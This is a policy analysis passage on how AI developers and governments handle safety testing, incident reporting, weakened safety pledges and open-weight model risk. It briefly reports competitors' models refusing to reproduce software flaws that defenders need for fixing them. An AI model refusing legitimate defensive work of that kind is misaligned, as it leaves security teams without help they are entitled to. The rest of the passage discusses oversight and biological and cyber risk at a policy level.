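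Most of the largest firms published their frameworks and then loosened them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if a model became too dangerous. It now says it would consider pausing, depending partly on competitors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar promises. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety group, and the company told the institute that outside testers finished only after broad internal use had begun. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

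Incident reporting is weak among developers of every size. The institute found no public policy from Mistral on telling governments about serious incidents. Chinese rules require companies to report illegal content and misuse by users, but they are not designed for catastrophic failures. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, although it publishes regular reports on people misusing its models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share warnings about threats through an industry group, so smaller developers have to learn about those threats in other ways.

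### Cost, competition and the law

Cost explains missing tests better than it explains missing documents. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a free sample framework, based largely on the EU code, that any developer can copy. Expert testing is more expensive. Hiring 11 specialists, the number Anthropic used for biology and chemistry, for two weeks at $1,500 a day each would cost $165,000. That is around 1% of what it probably cost to train A.X K1, but 30% of Latam-GPT's whole budget. Developers could also find it harder to recruit people with the right knowledge than to pay them.

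Competition also discourages safeguards. Mistral advertises that Large 4 will do security work that other models refuse. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on one test because they won't reproduce a software flaw, a step defenders often need to take before fixing it. The need is real, as Hugging Face discovered when it was broken into, but Mistral would lose some of its appeal if it added stricter refusals.

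Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and argues that some large companies exaggerate them to win rules that would shut out smaller rivals. But large companies have mostly lobbied against such rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024, and Anthropic, the clearest exception, supported it only cautiously after changes. Large companies might still find such rules easier to comply with than Mistral would.

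The lack of a legal duty to test probably matters most. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that companies have little incentive to be highly transparent. Companies in China must assess and register their public chatbots, but no binding national rule there requires tests for weapons or loss-of-control risks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complain that Chinese developers defer entirely to government guidance, which one reviewer calls "complete passivity". These developers would presumably test more if the guidance changed.

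Developers do respond to legal deadlines. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) examines the training data summary that the EU requires for one of Mistral's small models. Mistral last updated the summary on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could start issuing fines. The reviewers gave it about 85 out of 100 for transparency, a great improvement on Mistral's disclosures about its models the previous December.

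### When weakness stops being a defence

A developer well behind the frontier can reasonably argue that its model adds little risk, since anyone who wanted to do harm could use a better one. This argument works for Apertus but less well for the leading Chinese start-ups. Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their stronger biological safeguards in mid-2025, and OpenAI used them for GPT-5.2 that December. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be similar overall to GPT-5.2. Unless GLM-5.2 is much weaker in biology than in other subjects, Z.ai has published the kind of model that OpenAI sells only with extra safeguards.

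The risk an open-weight model adds also depends on what else an attacker could use. Claude and GPT are more capable, but their developers can watch for misuse and close accounts, so an open-weight model should be compared with the best model that has no working safeguards. While Moonshot has the best open-weight model, it can't argue that its model is too weak to add risk. SK Telecom and Upstage still can, because a person planning an attack would gain nothing by choosing their models over Moonshot's. They could no longer argue this if they caught up, or if the Chinese companies stopped publishing weights.

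The evidence that language models help people make biological weapons is still disputed. In 2024 Mensch said the claim had little scientific support, which was a fair criticism then. Since then OpenAI has put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology, while Google judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its own threshold. None of the nine companies in the index has run a controlled trial to measure how much its current flagship helps people do harm. This uncertainty is a reason to test models, especially before publishing their weights. There is less doubt about cybersecurity, since Mistral itself describes Large 4 as one of the world's strongest models.

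### When the sponsor is also the examiner

A government that pays for a model often runs the body best placed to test it. Cohere has promised to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but Canada's shares in the company could lose value if the institute found and published a serious flaw. In South Korea, the science ministry funds the model contest, picks the winners and oversees the national AI safety institute. The contest's scoring had no separate category for safety. Britain has no national model, but its AI Security Institute is in the same department as the fund that invests in British AI start-ups.

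Published tests by a national institute of a model that its own government funded are hard to find. The nearest case is probably a 2025 joint exercise, led by Singapore, in which France and several other countries tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. The models' safeguards were somewhat less reliable in languages other than English. French authorities may also have been among the state authorities that tested Mistral's Large 4, and the French government is a Mistral customer.

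Institutes have been more willing to publish results on other countries' models than on their own countries'. CAISI has assessed models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and joined Britain in testing Kimi K3. An American agency could be tempted to find fault with Chinese models, and a Canadian one to go easy on Cohere. Allied governments could reduce the risk of leniency by testing each other's models and agreeing to publish the results, good or bad. They could also make published tests a condition of funding, which Canada's announced terms for Cohere do not appear to do.
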